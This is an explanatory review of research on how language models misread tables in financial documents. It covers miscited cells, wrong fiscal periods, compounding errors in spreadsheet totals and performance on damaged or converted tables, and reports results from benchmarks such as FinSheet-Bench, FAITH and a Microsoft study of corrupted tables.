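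Partial credit can make a huge error look moderate. The rubric in *Beyond Knowledge to Agency* gives 3 points out of 5 for writing "ten thousand yuan" instead of "hundred million yuan", which makes the amount 10,000 times too small. Doulcet and colleagues found a similar weakness in an early version of their metric. It treated changes to some numbers as rewording, so the penalty was too small when a converter changed 35 to 3.5. After they corrected the rule, the share of test tables on which this error received the intended penalty rose from 56% to 98%.

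## Wrong cells, swapped columns and missing rows

A model can report a figure with the right sign and unit but take it from the wrong cell, such as the one for the previous year. Yang and colleagues made the most thorough count of such mistakes. They searched for data referencing errors in the full responses of nine open models, including the reasoning before the final answer.

### Miscited values and omitted rows

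Yang and colleagues divide these errors into two types. An incorrect citation is a single value that is wrong, invented or taken from the wrong row or column. Omitted information is one or more items missing from a set that the task requires, such as "all teams with more than 5 wins".

Their example of an incorrect citation uses a table of acting honours with "Organization" and "Award" columns. The model needed the award, "Best Supporting Actress", but took "Nikkan Sports Grand Prix (Fall)" from the Organization column and gave a wrong final answer. A Grand Prix is often a prize, so the entry looks as if it belongs under Award. In an income statement with two year columns, a cell from the wrong column looks even more plausible, because both columns hold amounts of money.

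Omissions do the most damage when a model has to count or add. In a table of 20 cycling results, Qwen3-8B listed only 19 and counted 16 first places instead of 17. For the invented company, a model that skips administrative expenses when calculating the FY2025 result gets 1,200 − 900 − 150 = 150 (in thousands of dollars) and reports a profit of $150,000 instead of a loss of $40,000, although every figure it used is correct.

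### A model as the judge

Yang and colleagues used another model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to check thousands of long responses. They split each response wherever the word "Wait" appeared, which reasoning models often write when they begin to recheck their work, and had Claude examine one segment at a time. They told it to check whether each copied value was in the table and belonged to the row and column that the response gave, and whether any list was missing items. They also told it to ignore mistakes in arithmetic and reasoning.

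The judge also received the correct answer to each question, because without it the judge sometimes accepted the response's misreading of the table. In one case, the question was which country had won the most silver medals. The model read the Soviet Union's 7 gold medals as silver and named that country, but the Soviet Union had won 3 silver medals and Sweden had won 4. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made the same column error when it checked the response without the correct answer, and found the error when it had the answer.

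Three annotators with PhD-level training reviewed 100 of the judgments and found 92.67% of them correct on average. The 100 came from a set with equal numbers of flagged and unflagged segments. Most ordinary segments contain no error, so the judge's accuracy could be different in normal use. The average also doesn't separate false alarms from missed errors. A rate of 5% or 6% for a model is therefore only a rough estimate.

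### How often the errors occurred

Yang and colleagues report three ratios, in which DRE stands for data referencing error:

- DRE rate = responses with an error ÷ all responses
- Correct-in-DRE ratio = correct responses with an error ÷ all responses with an error
- DRE-in-incorrect ratio = incorrect responses with an error ÷ all incorrect responses

The main test was WikiTableQuestions, a set of questions about Wikipedia tables. The published percentages for Qwen3-8B correspond to these counts:

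| Qwen3-8B on WikiTableQuestions | Referencing error | No referencing error | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Right final answer | 286 | 3,065 | 3,351 |
| Wrong final answer | 324 | 669 | 993 |
| **Total** | **610** | **3,734** | **4,344** |

The DRE rate is 610 ÷ 4,344, or 14.04%. The correct-in-DRE ratio is 286 ÷ 610, or 46.89%, and the DRE-in-incorrect ratio is 324 ÷ 993, or 32.63%.

Other models had much higher or lower rates on the same questions:

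| Model | Right final answers | Responses with a referencing error |
|---|---:|---:|
| gpt-oss-20b | 78.38% | 5.71% |
| Qwen3-8B | 77.14% | 14.04% |
| Table-R1-Zero-7B | 76.10% | 19.29% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 57.76% | 35.52% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 55.71% | 46.48% |
| Distill-Qwen-7B | 49.47% | 46.04% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 43.32% | 17.56% |

Accuracy is a poor guide to how reliably a model cites a table. Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b are about one percentage point apart in accuracy, but Qwen3-8B made referencing errors in about two and a half times as many responses. Table-R1-Zero-7B, a version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with extra training on table questions, is 33 points more accurate than the original but makes referencing errors slightly more often. Longer responses may explain part of this, since a model that quotes more values has more chances to misquote one. Llama 4 Scout's result may be worse than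 normal because the researchers ran a compressed version.

Qwen3-8B made referencing errors much more often on financial tables. On FinQA, a set of calculation questions based on company earnings reports, 33.57% of its responses contained such an error, compared with 10.55% on TableBench, a general test of table questions, and 14.06% on SciTab, a test of judging whether scientific tables support claims.

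Changing the table's format made little difference. The rate was 14.04% with JSON, 14.34% with Markdown and 17.54% with comma-separated text. The researchers also told Qwen3-8B, "Do not omit, miscite, or fabricate information," and asked it to make sure that every cited value matched the table. This lowered the rate only from 14.04% to 12.50% and barely changed accuracy.

### Right answers from wrong cells

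Qwen3-8B gave 610 responses with a referencing error, and 286 of them still ended in the right answer. A test that scores only answers would count those 286 as successes. On FinQA, 56.88% of the model's responses with a referencing error ended in the right answer. Of its right answers on FinQA, 30% came with at least one miscited or missing value, compared with about 9% on WikiTableQuestions.

In one SciTab example, Qwen3-8B took values from the wrong column. The table compared methods of scoring machine translations, and the claim was that one family of methods did best for every language pair. For Turkish to English, Qwen3-8B gave a rival method's result as 0.704 instead of 0.714, and the result of one of the winning methods as 0.744 instead of 0.762. Both wrong figures were the same methods' results for Chinese to English, one column to the right. Neither error affected the conclusion,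 because the best method scored 0.763.

SciTab asks true-or-false questions, which a model can often answer correctly despite making an error. Of the SciTab responses with an error, 65.57% reached the right answer. The published ratio for TableBench is 13.43%, but the other figures for that test imply about 35%.

Many products hide most of the model's reasoning, so the user may never see the misquoted value, but it may still be in the conversation when the user asks a follow-up question. The 14.04% is not a rate of silent inversions in final answers.

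The judge probably missed more errors in responses with right answers, because a final answer that matches the reference gives no sign of a mistake. The true share of referencing errors that end in a right answer may therefore be higher than 46.89%.

For the same reason, the link between referencing errors and wrong answers is hard to interpret. Qwen3-8B's final answer was wrong in 53% of the responses with a referencing error and in 18% of those without one. Some of that gap may exist because the judge found more errors in wrong answers, and some because a confusing table makes both kinds of mistake more likely. Yang and colleagues warn that the DRE-in-incorrect ratio is not the share of wrong answers that referencing errors caused. But accuracy rose when they used the judge to filter out flawed responses, so at least some of the errors probably cause wrong answers.

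### Larger and newer models

Yang and colleagues tested only small and mid-sized open models, and nobody seems to have published the same count for the newest models. The closest parallel for larger models is *FinReasoning* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), which tested 19 models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. One part of the test had 1,800 questions about a database of Chinese share prices and company figures. Each model had to answer and name the records and fields it had used.

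Across all 19 models, 32.24% of results had a right answer but evidence that didn't match the reference. Only 28.55% had both the right answer and matching evidence, so more than half of the right answers came with mismatched evidence. On calculation questions, 43.56% of results had a right answer with mismatched evidence.

Zhu and colleagues required the evidence to match exactly, so these percentages aren't rates of wrong cells. Some questions need weeks of daily prices, and a model that used the right prices but listed only some of the dates would count as a mismatch. The results also pool GPT-5 with models as small as 7 billion parameters. Still, they suggest that a right answer from a larger model is weak evidence that its cited sources are right.

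*TreasuryQA Bench* (Tambi, Shayegan and colleagues, 2026) tested ten AI agents, including some of the newest models, on 70 questions about 1,435 scanned US Treasury publications. Each agent had to find the right document and return one exact figure. Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded in 64.8% of its attempts, Gemini 4 Argon in 60.0% and GPT-6.1 Sol in 51.4%. Across the ten agents, most failed attempts ended in a wrong number rather than no answer. When Claude Opus 5.5 gave a number, it was wrong 31% of the time, compared with 17% for Gemini 4 Argon.

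The most common cause was a misread digit in a scan, not a wrong cell. But an agent could easily pick the wrong row for one question, which asked for the 1945 balance of the states' unemployment accounts, excluding the railroad account. The correct figure, about $6.7 billion, is in the "Subtotal" row. The "Total" row includes the railroad account and shows $7.3 billion, and neither label appears in the question.

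Tambi and colleagues listed plausible wrong answers for each question, such as a misread cell, a figure from a neighbouring row or year, or a flipped sign. While drafting the questions, they had Claude Sonnet 5.5 try all 70 with text already extracted from the scans. It answered 23 correctly and gave one of the listed wrong answers on 39, more than half. Some of those 39 errors may come from digits misread during extraction, so the figure isn't a count of wrong cells.

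### The wrong year or quarter

In financial questions, the wrong column often means the wrong period. In one *Fin-RATE* example, a model compared a company's revenue by region over two years. The correct percentages were 70% for 2022 and 65% for 2023. The model gave both numbers but swapped the years, which turned a fall of 5 percentage points into a rise. Time mismatches like this made up about 5% of errors on the test's multi-year questions. The test covered 17 models, from GPT-5 to small financial models. Most of their other errors were broader failures, such as misunderstanding the question.

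Wrong periods were a much larger share of the errors when agents looked up single figures. *FinRetrieval* tested agents using models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google on 500 questions. Eight of the setups had access to Daloopa's financial database, and the researchers, who work for Daloopa, traced 501 wrong answers from these setups to mistakes by the agent. Of these, 213 (43%) involved the wrong period and 35 (7%) were sign errors.

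The most accurate setup, Claude Opus 4.5 with extended reasoning, answered 90.8% of the questions correctly. It made only one sign error, but 29 of its 46 errors involved the wrong period. The eight setups averaged about 27 such errors, so it was no better than the others overall at choosing the period.

Many of these errors came from the names of fiscal years. A Japanese company's fiscal year often runs from April to March, and Daloopa's database labels the year from April 2022 to March 2023 as 2022. When a question asked for the fiscal year ended March 2023, an agent requested 2023 and received the following year's revenue. Accuracy was 95.8% for non-US companies whose year ends in December and 64.7% for those whose year ends in March, although there were only 17 questions in the March group.

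Quarters cause the same problem. The fourth quarter of Smith & Wesson's fiscal 2015 ended in April 2015, but agents asked about that quarter looked for figures from October to December 2015.

The researchers blame the database's undocumented labels more than the models' reasoning. A person using the same database could make the same mistake, but the user still gets an inverted answer with no sign of the error.

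Sometimes it is hard to tell whether the model's answer or the answer key has the year wrong. In its test of chatbots without database access, Daloopa asked for the overseas building backlog of the Japanese contractor Hazama Ando at the end of fiscal 2022. The expected answer was 10,969 million yen, but ChatGPT and Grok 4 both gave 14,569 million, which Daloopa identifies as the fiscal 2023 figure. However, Grok's answer said this was the figure for the year ended March 2023 and called that year fiscal 2022, as Daloopa's database would. Either Grok attached the wrong figure to the right year, or the answer key uses a different convention for this company.

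Out of 500 answers from each model, Daloopa counted 24 from ChatGPT (about 5%) and 39 from Grok (about 8%) that were for a neighbouring period or the latest twelve months. The rate was also about 5% across the eight *FinRetrieval* setups. Nandula's small models took about 3% of their answers from the wrong period or column, even though they were given the right pages. These tests differ too much to rank the models, but wrong periods were a regular source of error in all of them.

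ChatGPT correctly answered 42.4% of the 170 questions about companies whose fiscal year differed from the calendar year, compared with about 75% of the other questions. Using figures from the wrong period may not explain the whole gap, because information about many of these companies may also be harder to find.

A model that answers questions by writing code can still use the wrong year's table, and the code will run without an error message. *Data Analysis in the Wild* (2026) examined the errors Gemini 2.5 Flash made when working this way. In 4.3% of these errors, the model chose the wrong table from a set, for example because it hadn't checked the accompanying notes to see which table covered the year in the question.

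A model can also pick the right years but the wrong length of period. *Are the Financial Reasoning from LLMs Credible?* describes questions about how much a company's cash flow grew in a quarter compared with the same quarter a year earlier. Models tend to calculate the growth from the current-year and prior-year columns of the annual cash flow statement. But each column covers twelve months, so finding the fourth quarter's cash flow requires subtracting the first nine months from the full year.

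Suppose a company's operations brought in these amounts of cash:

| In thousands of dollars | FY2025 | FY2024 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Full year | 60 | 50 |
| First nine months | 50 | 30 |
| Fourth quarter | 10 | 20 |

Cash flow rose by 20% over the full year but fell by half in the fourth quarter. A model that answers "20%" for the quarter has copied both annual figures and calculated the change correctly, but it reports a sharp fall as growth. The test makes this harder by leaving out the nine-month report, so the right response is that the information is insufficient, even though two columns in the table seem to answer the question.

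## How errors grow with table size, layout and calculation

The fourth-quarter comparison depends on only four cells. Many spreadsheet questions depend on dozens or hundreds of cells, and a model can make a mistake with any one of them. FinSheet-Bench, Ravnik and colleagues' test of models on private equity spreadsheets, measures how accuracy changes as files get larger and questions need more calculation.

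### How FinSheet-Bench works

A private equity fund buys companies and tries to sell them later at a profit. Its managers send investors spreadsheets with a row for each company, showing what the fund paid, how much the company owed and whether the fund has sold it. These files are confidential, so Ravnik and colleagues copied the layouts of eight real ones and filled them with invented companies and figures. They made two variants of each file by deleting about a third of the rows and changing the layout, which gave 24 files. In some variants, they moved each fund's name from a column to a row above the fund's companies.

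The test has 16 question templates. Three of them ask about a particular company or fund, and the researchers used each of these with three different names per file, so a file had up to 22 questions. Each model received about 500 questions in total. The ten model configurations ranged from GPT-3.5-Turbo to Gemini 3.1 Pro. They included GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 both with and without reasoning mode, in which a model works through a problem at length before it answers. The researchers gave each model the whole file as comma-separated text, without the original formatting, and asked for a direct, concise answer. They did not test agents that run code, which they left for later work.

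The grading was fairly lenient. A number counted as correct if it was within 5% of the right one, so 1,150 would pass for 1,200. A list could pass with a quarter of its items missing, and the automatic rules ignored order even when the question asked for a sorted list. About half of the answers could not be graded by these rules. Two smaller models judged those, and the researchers reviewed the 161 cases where the models disagreed.

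### Results by question and by file

Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 82.4% of the questions correctly. GPT-5.2 with reasoning scored 80.4%, and Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning and Gemini 3 Pro both scored 80.2%. GPT-4o, released in 2024, scored 54.1%.

The type of question made a large difference. In the table below, the top three models are Gemini 3.1 Pro and the reasoning versions of GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. EBITDA is profit before interest, taxes and the gradual write-down of assets.

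| Type | Example | All ten | Top three |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Lookup | What did the fund pay for this company? | 89.1% | 93.6% |
| Listing | Which companies are in the newest fund? | 85.5% | 93.3% |
| Filtering | Which funds still hold unsold companies? | 70.9% | 84.1% |
| Sorting | List all companies by EBITDA at purchase. | 37.5% | 79.2% |
| Totals, averages and extremes | What was the average company value at purchase in each fund? | 53.7% | 76.2% |
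| Counting | How many unsold companies does each fund hold? | 41.7% | 66.7% |
| Medians of ratios | What is the median ratio of net debt to EBITDA? | 19.6% | 33.3% |

The "lookup" category includes more than finding one cell. It also covers counting the funds in a file, which can require scanning the whole sheet, and even top models did this correctly only 83% of the time. But four of the five best models made no mistakes when asked what a company was worth at purchase.

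A median of ratios takes far more steps, because the model has to find two figures for every company, divide one by the other, sort the results and pick the middle one. The top three models gave the right answer in only a third of their attempts, even with the 5% tolerance.

Average accuracy across the models ranged from 86.2% on the easiest file, which had about 59 companies, to 48.6% on the largest, which had 152 companies in eight funds. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was much less affected. It answered 18 of the 22 questions on the largest file correctly (82%), while GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 each answered 12 correctly (55%) with reasoning.

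For the top three models, text length explains only about 30% of the variation in accuracy between files. Across all models, accuracy was lower on a file with 34 companies (56.8%) than on one with 114 (70.7%).

Layout also affects scores, but it is hard to say which features lower them. Two variants of the same file each had about 59 companies in five funds, yet one scored 55.2% and the other 86.2%. Ravnik and colleagues suggest that the first scored badly because it had lost its fund column, but the second had lost that column too, so this can't be the whole explanation. The higher-scoring variant showed average values under each fund, which may have let models look up some answers instead of calculating them. In another file, however, a variant with summary rows but no fund column scored 63.1%, slightly below the 67.2% for a variant that kept its fund column but had no summary rows.

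Reasoning mode raised GPT-5.2's score from 57.7% to 80.4% and Claude Opus 4.6's from 66.7% to 80.2%. GPT-5.2's average output grew from 106 tokens to 1,118. Without reasoning, a model has to state the average of dozens of figures almost immediately, so writing out the steps plausibly helps. Ravnik and colleagues warn that developers change several settings at once in this mode, so the test can't isolate the effect of the reasoning itself.

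### Misreading or miscalculating

A wrong total or average can come from reading the wrong cells or from getting the arithmetic wrong. Suppose a fund paid 100, 120, 140, 160 and 280 (in millions of dollars) for five companies, an average of 160. A model would get 130 if it missed the last row (520 ÷ 4), or if it read all five rows but added them up to 650 (650 ÷ 5). FinSheet-Bench grades only the answer, so its scores don't show which error occurred.

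Ravnik and colleagues attribute most of the errors to weak reasoning rather than to the text format. The counting results don't fit this explanation neatly. Counting needs almost no arithmetic, yet the top three models did worse at it than at totals and averages. The researchers suggest that models struggle to find where one fund ends and the next begins in the converted text, which is a reading problem, but they also list counting among the failures that point to weak reasoning.

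A proposed controlled experiment would separate reading errors from arithmetic errors. A simple version would ask a model for each input on its own, then give it the correct inputs and ask only for the calculation. Without such an experiment, the steep fall in accuracy from lookups to medians is weak evidence of bad arithmetic, because reading errors alone could produce a similar pattern.

### How small reading errors compound

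If a model reads each cell correctly with probability p, and its errors are independent of one another, the probability that it reads all n cells correctly is:

pⁿ

If a model reads each cell correctly 98% of the time, the probability that it reads all 20 cells in a sum correctly is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%. The table also shows the result for 152 cells, the number needed for a total over every company in the largest FinSheet-Bench file.

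| Accuracy per cell | All 20 cells correct | All 152 cells correct |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 98% | 67% | 5% |
| 99% | 82% | 22% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 86% |

A test of single lookups therefore needs many questions to be a useful guide to accuracy on totals. Each model in FinSheet-Bench answered at most 72 questions about a company's value at purchase. A model with a true accuracy of 96% would still have about a 5% chance of getting all 72 right. The same model would read all 20 cells of a sum correctly only 44% of the time.

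These percentages aren't predictions of how often a total will be right, because some reading errors change the total only slightly. In a sum of 20 equal amounts, reading one as half its size changes the total by 2.5%, which would pass with a 5% tolerance. Flipping the sign of one changes the total by 10%, which would fail.

Errors in different cells are often not independent. A model that adds up the wrong year's column gets every cell wrong at once. If choosing the column is its only source of error, and it chooses correctly 98% of the time, then its sums are right 98% of the time, however long the column is. Real performance probably lies between this and the case where errors are independent.

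*SpreadsheetBench 2* (2026), which tests agents on completing and repairing business workbooks, offers evidence that errors cluster, with many in some workbooks and none in others. Its financial modelling tasks require changes to 1,165 cells on average. Claude Opus 4.6 got 90% of those cells right in a typical task, and produced a completely correct workbook in 34% of the tasks. If its errors had been independent, a completely correct workbook of that size would have been practically impossible.

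Formulas are one reason errors grow, since a wrong cell changes every cell that depends on it. In one banking workbook, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote textbook formulas, such as total equity divided by the number of shares, but referenced the wrong rows. Only 4.1% of the cells it had to fill were right. Across all the tasks it failed, the most common causes were inspecting the workbook too little and choosing the wrong cells to change.

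### Hidden figures in annual reports

Unlike FinSheet-Bench, which uses invented data, *FAITH* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tested models on the annual reports of large US companies. It took sentences from the section in which managers explain the year's results and hid one figure, as in "revenue increased by [hidden] in 2024". The model had to restore the number and its unit from the tables in that section, about 19 per report, the text that introduced each table, and the sentences before and after the incomplete one. The method takes little effort because the report already contains the correct answer.

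The researchers sorted the figures by the work needed to recover them. A lookup takes one cell, while figures in the hardest group need several steps or at least three different measures, such as debt, price and ownership. Financial experts checked a smaller set of 300 figures from nine companies by hand. For the main set of 2,406 figures from 453 companies, the researchers kept only those that three language models all judged recoverable.

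| Model | Lookups, expert set | Hardest group, expert set | Lookups, main set | Hardest group, main set |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96.7% | 6 of 8 | 91.8% | 9 of 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 96.2% | 3 of 8 | 97.0% | 8 of 10 |
| GPT-4.1 | 93.9% | 3 of 8 | 91.1% | 3 of 10 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 66.0% | 0 of 8 | 34.7% | 1 of 10 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that accuracy falls steadily as the reasoning gets harder. The expert set mostly supports this, but its two hardest groups contain only 8 and 10 figures, so a single answer changes a score by at least 10 points. In the main set, Gemini 2.5 Pro did better on calculations with two measures (96.3%) than on lookups.

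The main set also leaves out some of the hardest cases. The researchers took each figure's category from the models that recovered it correctly, so a figure that no model recovered correctly has no category. That probably explains why the categories total 2,386 figures rather than 2,406.

Scale errors help explain Llama-3.3-70B's poor score on simple lookups. It often found the right number but left out the scale, for example by writing "$150" for "$150 million". Correcting these errors alone would raise its overall accuracy on the main set from 37.0% to 57.7%.

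One example from the test is clearly a failure of calculation rather than of reading. A fund had bought 90% of a venture, which then bought a shopping centre for $62.1 million, and the hidden figure was the price of the fund's stake. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 both ignored the mortgage and answered $55.9 million, which is 90% of $62.1 million. The table gave the reporting company's share of the mortgage as $7.2 million and its ownership as 18.1%, which implies a total mortgage of about $39.8 million. Subtracting this from the purchase price leaves about $22.3 million, and 90% of that is $20.1 million. Gemini 2.5 Pro followed these steps with slightly different rounding and got $20.2 million, the figure in the report. The other two models used numbers taken directly from the text, but their answer was nearly three times the reported figure.

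### How far newer models have closed the gap

Nobody seems to have published FinSheet-Bench scores for Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4. They can be compared indirectly with Gemini 3.1 Pro, the top scorer on that benchmark, because it also has scores on several newer tests.

*GDP.xlsx* (Garre, Mehta and Chen, 2026) gave agents 70 questions that professionals had written about complete workbooks and data files, which hold 2.18 million filled cells in total. The agents could run code, and an answer passed only if it met every requirement on an expert's list. Vals AI's *Excel Modeling Benchmark* (2026) has agents build financial models that would take a person at least five hours, and gives partial credit. *DAYJOB*, from Surge AI, the company that also produced the workbook questions, includes a test of long finance assignments.

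| Test | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Best score |
|---|---:|---:|
| Garre and colleagues: workbook questions | 10.3% | 38.3% (Gemini 4 Argon) |
| Vals AI: financial models, version 1.0 | 52.6% | 76.7% (Claude Fable 5.1) |
| Surge AI: finance assignments | 0.3% | 42.5% (Claude Opus 5.5) |

Scores on all three tests have risen sharply since early 2026, so the newest models would very probably beat 82.4% on FinSheet-Bench. It is harder to say by how much, because these tests measure agents working with tools rather than models reading a table as text. *MBABench* (2026), another test of finance spreadsheets, identifies the software around a model as one of the main influences on its score.

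The top scores on the financial modelling test have risen more slowly in recent months. Vals AI's *Independent Evaluation, Unbiased Benchmarks* lists Claude Fable 5.2 at 77.4%, Gemini 4 Neon at 76.5% and GPT-6.2 Astra at 76.0% on version 1.1, which uses a different model as the judge. All three scores are close to the best score on the earlier version.

Language models are still weak at long chains of calculation. On version 1.0, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 87% on summaries of company data but 70% on models that value a company from its forecast cash flows. Vals AI explains that a valuation model of this kind is one long chain, so an early error spreads through the rest. When agents built workbooks from scratch, Claude Fable 5.1 passed 89% of the formula checks but only 64% of the number checks. A formula passes if it points to the right cells, even if one of them contains a wrong figure, so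 many of the wrong numbers probably came from wrong inputs rather than faulty formulas.

Questions about company filings show a similar divide. In Vals AI's *Finance Agent v2* (2026), the best scores in June were above 70% for analysing earnings and for general questions about filings, but no model scored above 23% on financial modelling or on comparing the prices of past acquisitions. The best overall score was 57.9%. On version 2.1, Vals AI reports 69.5% for Claude Fable 5.2 and 68.6% for Gemini 4 Neon, although changes to the test may account for some of the increase.

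The 38.3% score on the workbook questions understates how much of each answer was right. Each question has about 11 requirements, and a model that met each one independently 92% of the time would pass about 39% of the questions. The questions are also harder than everyday requests because the professionals based them on work in which earlier models had failed.

Garre and colleagues examined four failed answers in detail, and in each the agent had missed evidence that was in the file. One question was which codes a health survey uses to record housebound patients. GPT-6 Astra gave three of the eight codes. Their values were correct, so a reader checking each one against the file would find no mistake.

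Another question was which products were ready for production. GPT-6 Astra recommended two that looked equally ready on the main status sheet, and added that the workbook didn't identify who was handling a pending certification. A different sheet did, and it showed that only one of the two products was cleared.

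## Damaged tables and page images

Most of the tests so far gave models correct tables. In ordinary use, software often has to extract the table from a PDF, a scan or a web page first, and it can move a column or misread a character. A reversal that reaches the user this way still counts as a silent inversion, even if the model read its input correctly.

### How tables get damaged

Here is the invented company's income statement after a converter has placed the FY2025 column one row too low:

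```
,FY2025,FY2024
Revenue,,1000
Cost of sales,1200,-780
Gross profit,-900,220
Selling expenses,300,-90
Administrative expenses,-150,-110
Operating profit or loss,-190,20
,-40,
```

All twelve figures are still in the table, but a model that reads the FY2025 operating result as −190 reports a loss of $190,000 instead of $40,000. A person would probably notice the blank revenue cell and the unlabeled −40, and move the column back up.

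A sideways shift can be harder to spot. If the company received an insurance payout of 30 in FY2024 and none in FY2025, the FY2025 cell in that row is empty. A converter that skips empty cells moves the 30 to the left, where it becomes FY2025 income. Doulcet and colleagues class this as a critical error, as they do when a footnote mark is merged into a number. For example, a gross profit of 300 with a small 2 beside it for note 2 can become 3002.

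Converters also merge rows, for example by putting "Selling expenses" and "Administrative expenses" in one row with "150 190". They can also split one row over two lines, so that the second line looks like a new record with most of its values missing. Scanned pages add misread characters, such as an S for a 5 or a letter O for a zero.

### Testing models on damaged tables

Dutta and colleagues at Microsoft deliberately damaged tables to see whether models would repair them. They started with 500 questions about Wikipedia tables and used a program to make 3,891 damaged versions. Claude Opus 4.5 then removed the versions that had lost their meaning and those where the damage did not affect finding the answer. Five people checked the remaining 640 and accepted 506. Each accepted version has one kind of damage, and the original answer is still correct.

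The researchers tested GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 in five set-ups each, varying how the model received the table and whether it could run code. The ten set-ups scored between 70% and 88% on intact tables. On damaged ones they averaged 68%, with Claude at 73% and GPT-5.4 at 63%. The best set-up, in which Claude received the table as text and could run code, fell from 87.55% to 78.85%. Smaller models did far worse. TableGPT2-7B, a model trained specifically for tables, fell from 47% to 11%.

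Because the damage always affects the search for the answer, these scores measure how well models cope with such damage, not how often it leads to wrong answers in everyday use. The annotators judged that people could repair these tables, but there is no human score to compare with the models' scores.

Dutta and colleagues then added instructions for handling damaged tables to the prompt. The average across the ten set-ups rose from 68% to 74%, and the best score from 78.85% to 84.46%. The gains in the best set-up depended heavily on the kind of damage:

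| Damage | Questions | No warning | Warning |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Row shifted sideways | 56 | 100% | 100% |
| Stray characters in a value | 38 | 95% | 95% |
| Decimal and thousands separators swapped | 70 | 90% | 91% |
| One entry split across rows or columns | 31 | 87% | 94% |
| Look-alike characters confused | 101 | 79% | 91% |
| Footnote marks inserted | 22 | 77% | 82% |
| Labels that don't fit their values | 32 | 75% | 81% |
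| Cells, rows or columns merged | 95 | 67% | 75% |
| Columns shifted up or down | 61 | 52% | 57% |

Questions about columns shifted up or down stayed hard even with the warning. In the researchers' detailed results, Claude answered 43 of these 61 questions correctly (70.49%) when it received the file without a preview and opened it with code. This is higher than the 35 (57.38%) they report as the ceiling. GPT-5.4, reading text without code, got 16 right without the warning and 14 with it. That difference could be chance, though the researchers suggest that a model warned of damage sometimes rearranges a table wrongly.

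The best set-up made no mistakes on sideways shifts, probably because they are easier to spot than downward ones. In a Wikipedia table, moving a row sideways may put a country under "Year". Moving a column down leaves every value under the right heading and with the right type, so the error shows only when a value is compared with the rest of its row.

If that explanation is right, the perfect score is little reassurance for anyone working with financial statements, where a figure misplaced in the neighbouring year's column still looks plausible.

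### Do models assume that tables are sound?

Dutta and colleagues conclude that models are strongly biased toward assuming that tables are well formed. They think a model either overlooks the damage or discards the odd entries as noise, when it should put them back in place.

The effect of the warning supports this explanation for some kinds of damage. Claude's score on confused characters rose from 79% to 91% when only the instructions changed, so it could repair many of those values but had not been doing so by default. The explanation is weaker for shifted columns. Claude still failed on many of them after the warning to look for damage, which suggests that it could not find the shift or could not undo it.

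Training on damaged tables is another possible remedy, but the evidence for it is limited. After training on about 500 examples, Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, improved from 30% to 39% on damaged tables. It also improved from 33% to 56% on intact ones, so much of the gain on damaged tables may have come from general practice with table questions.

When a damaged table has lost data that can't be recovered, a model should say so. In *TabularMath*, Tian, Zhou and colleagues (2025) turned school mathematics problems into tables and prepared 1,000 faulty ones. They removed a figure that the question needs from half of these, and added a figure that conflicts with the rest to the other half. An equivalent conflict in the invented statement would be a FY2025 gross profit of 350 when revenue and cost of sales imply 300. They told the models that a table might have gaps, and counted how often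 each model declined to answer.

GPT-4 rejected 80.2% of the questions with missing figures but only 21.1% of those with contradictions. DeepSeek-V3 rejected 83% and 68%, and Llama 3.1 8B about 10% of each. The warning mentioned omissions, which may partly explain why so many models missed the contradictions. All of these models are now old. Qwen2.5 3B, one of the smallest, rejected 79% and 70%, but Tian and colleagues attribute such high scores to small models refusing most questions. *How well do LLMs reason over tabular data, really?* (2025) also reports that models too rarely acknowledge missing values.

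When Tian and colleagues warned models that the tables might be faulty, every model got fewer questions right on sound tables. Dutta and colleagues gave their warning only with damaged tables, so their reported gains don't account for this loss. If a warning raises accuracy by 6 percentage points on damaged tables and lowers it by 1 point on sound ones, it improves overall accuracy only when more than one table in seven is damaged, so it could make results worse for a company that mostly handles clean spreadsheets.

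### Finding an error and repairing it

A model that flags a possible fault in a table still has to find the bad cells and choose what to use in their place. *Understanding Errors in LLM-Based Question Answering over Imperfect Tables*, which introduced the idea of critical cells, tests each step in a separate experiment. The tables contained missing or invalid values, outliers, inconsistent formats or logical contradictions.

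In the first experiment, the researchers used 60 questions whose answers did not depend on row order. They gathered the rows with relevant errors into a block and moved it from the front of the table to the back in five steps. The table's contents and the right answer stayed the same. Each model had to list the rows with relevant errors and succeeded only if it found all of them.

| Model, without code | Errors at the front | Errors at the back |
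|---|---:|---:|
| Qwen Plus | 61.1% | 72.8% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 47.8% | 59.4% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 43.9% | 60.6% |

When the models could inspect the table with code, the gap between front and back shrank to between 3 and 7 points, which could be due to chance.

Spreading the faulty rows out also made them harder to find. Qwen Plus found all of them in 72.3% of cases when they were close together and in 56.1% when they were far apart. Spacing mattered even more in a follow-up with missing values in other tables, where Qwen-Turbo fell from 80.5% to 48.0%. The effect of position was less regular there. This is a problem for long ledgers, where faulty entries may be hundreds of rows apart. It also led the researchers to try having models check several shuffled copies of a table.

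In the second experiment, models answered 154 questions from three versions of each table. One was the faulty original. In another, a marker around each relevant error told the model that the value was wrong. In the last, the researchers had already applied corrections that human reviewers had worked out, and had removed the rows that nobody could repair. These are the results with code:

| Model, with code | Original | Errors marked | Errors repaired |
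|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen Plus | 46.8% | 56.5% | 98.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 25.3% | 33.8% | 92.9% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 47.4% | 58.4% | 97.4% |

Marking the errors raised accuracy by 8 to 11 points, though these gains may have been due to chance. Repairing the errors added another 39.0 to 59.1 points.

Marking an operating result of 40 as wrong would still leave the model to work out −40 from the rows above. If the value can't be calculated from the rest of the table, the model has to identify it as lost and leave the row out. Models given repaired tables didn't have to do this work, and with code they got nearly everything right. They had trouble choosing the replacement values, but the calculation itself was easy for them.

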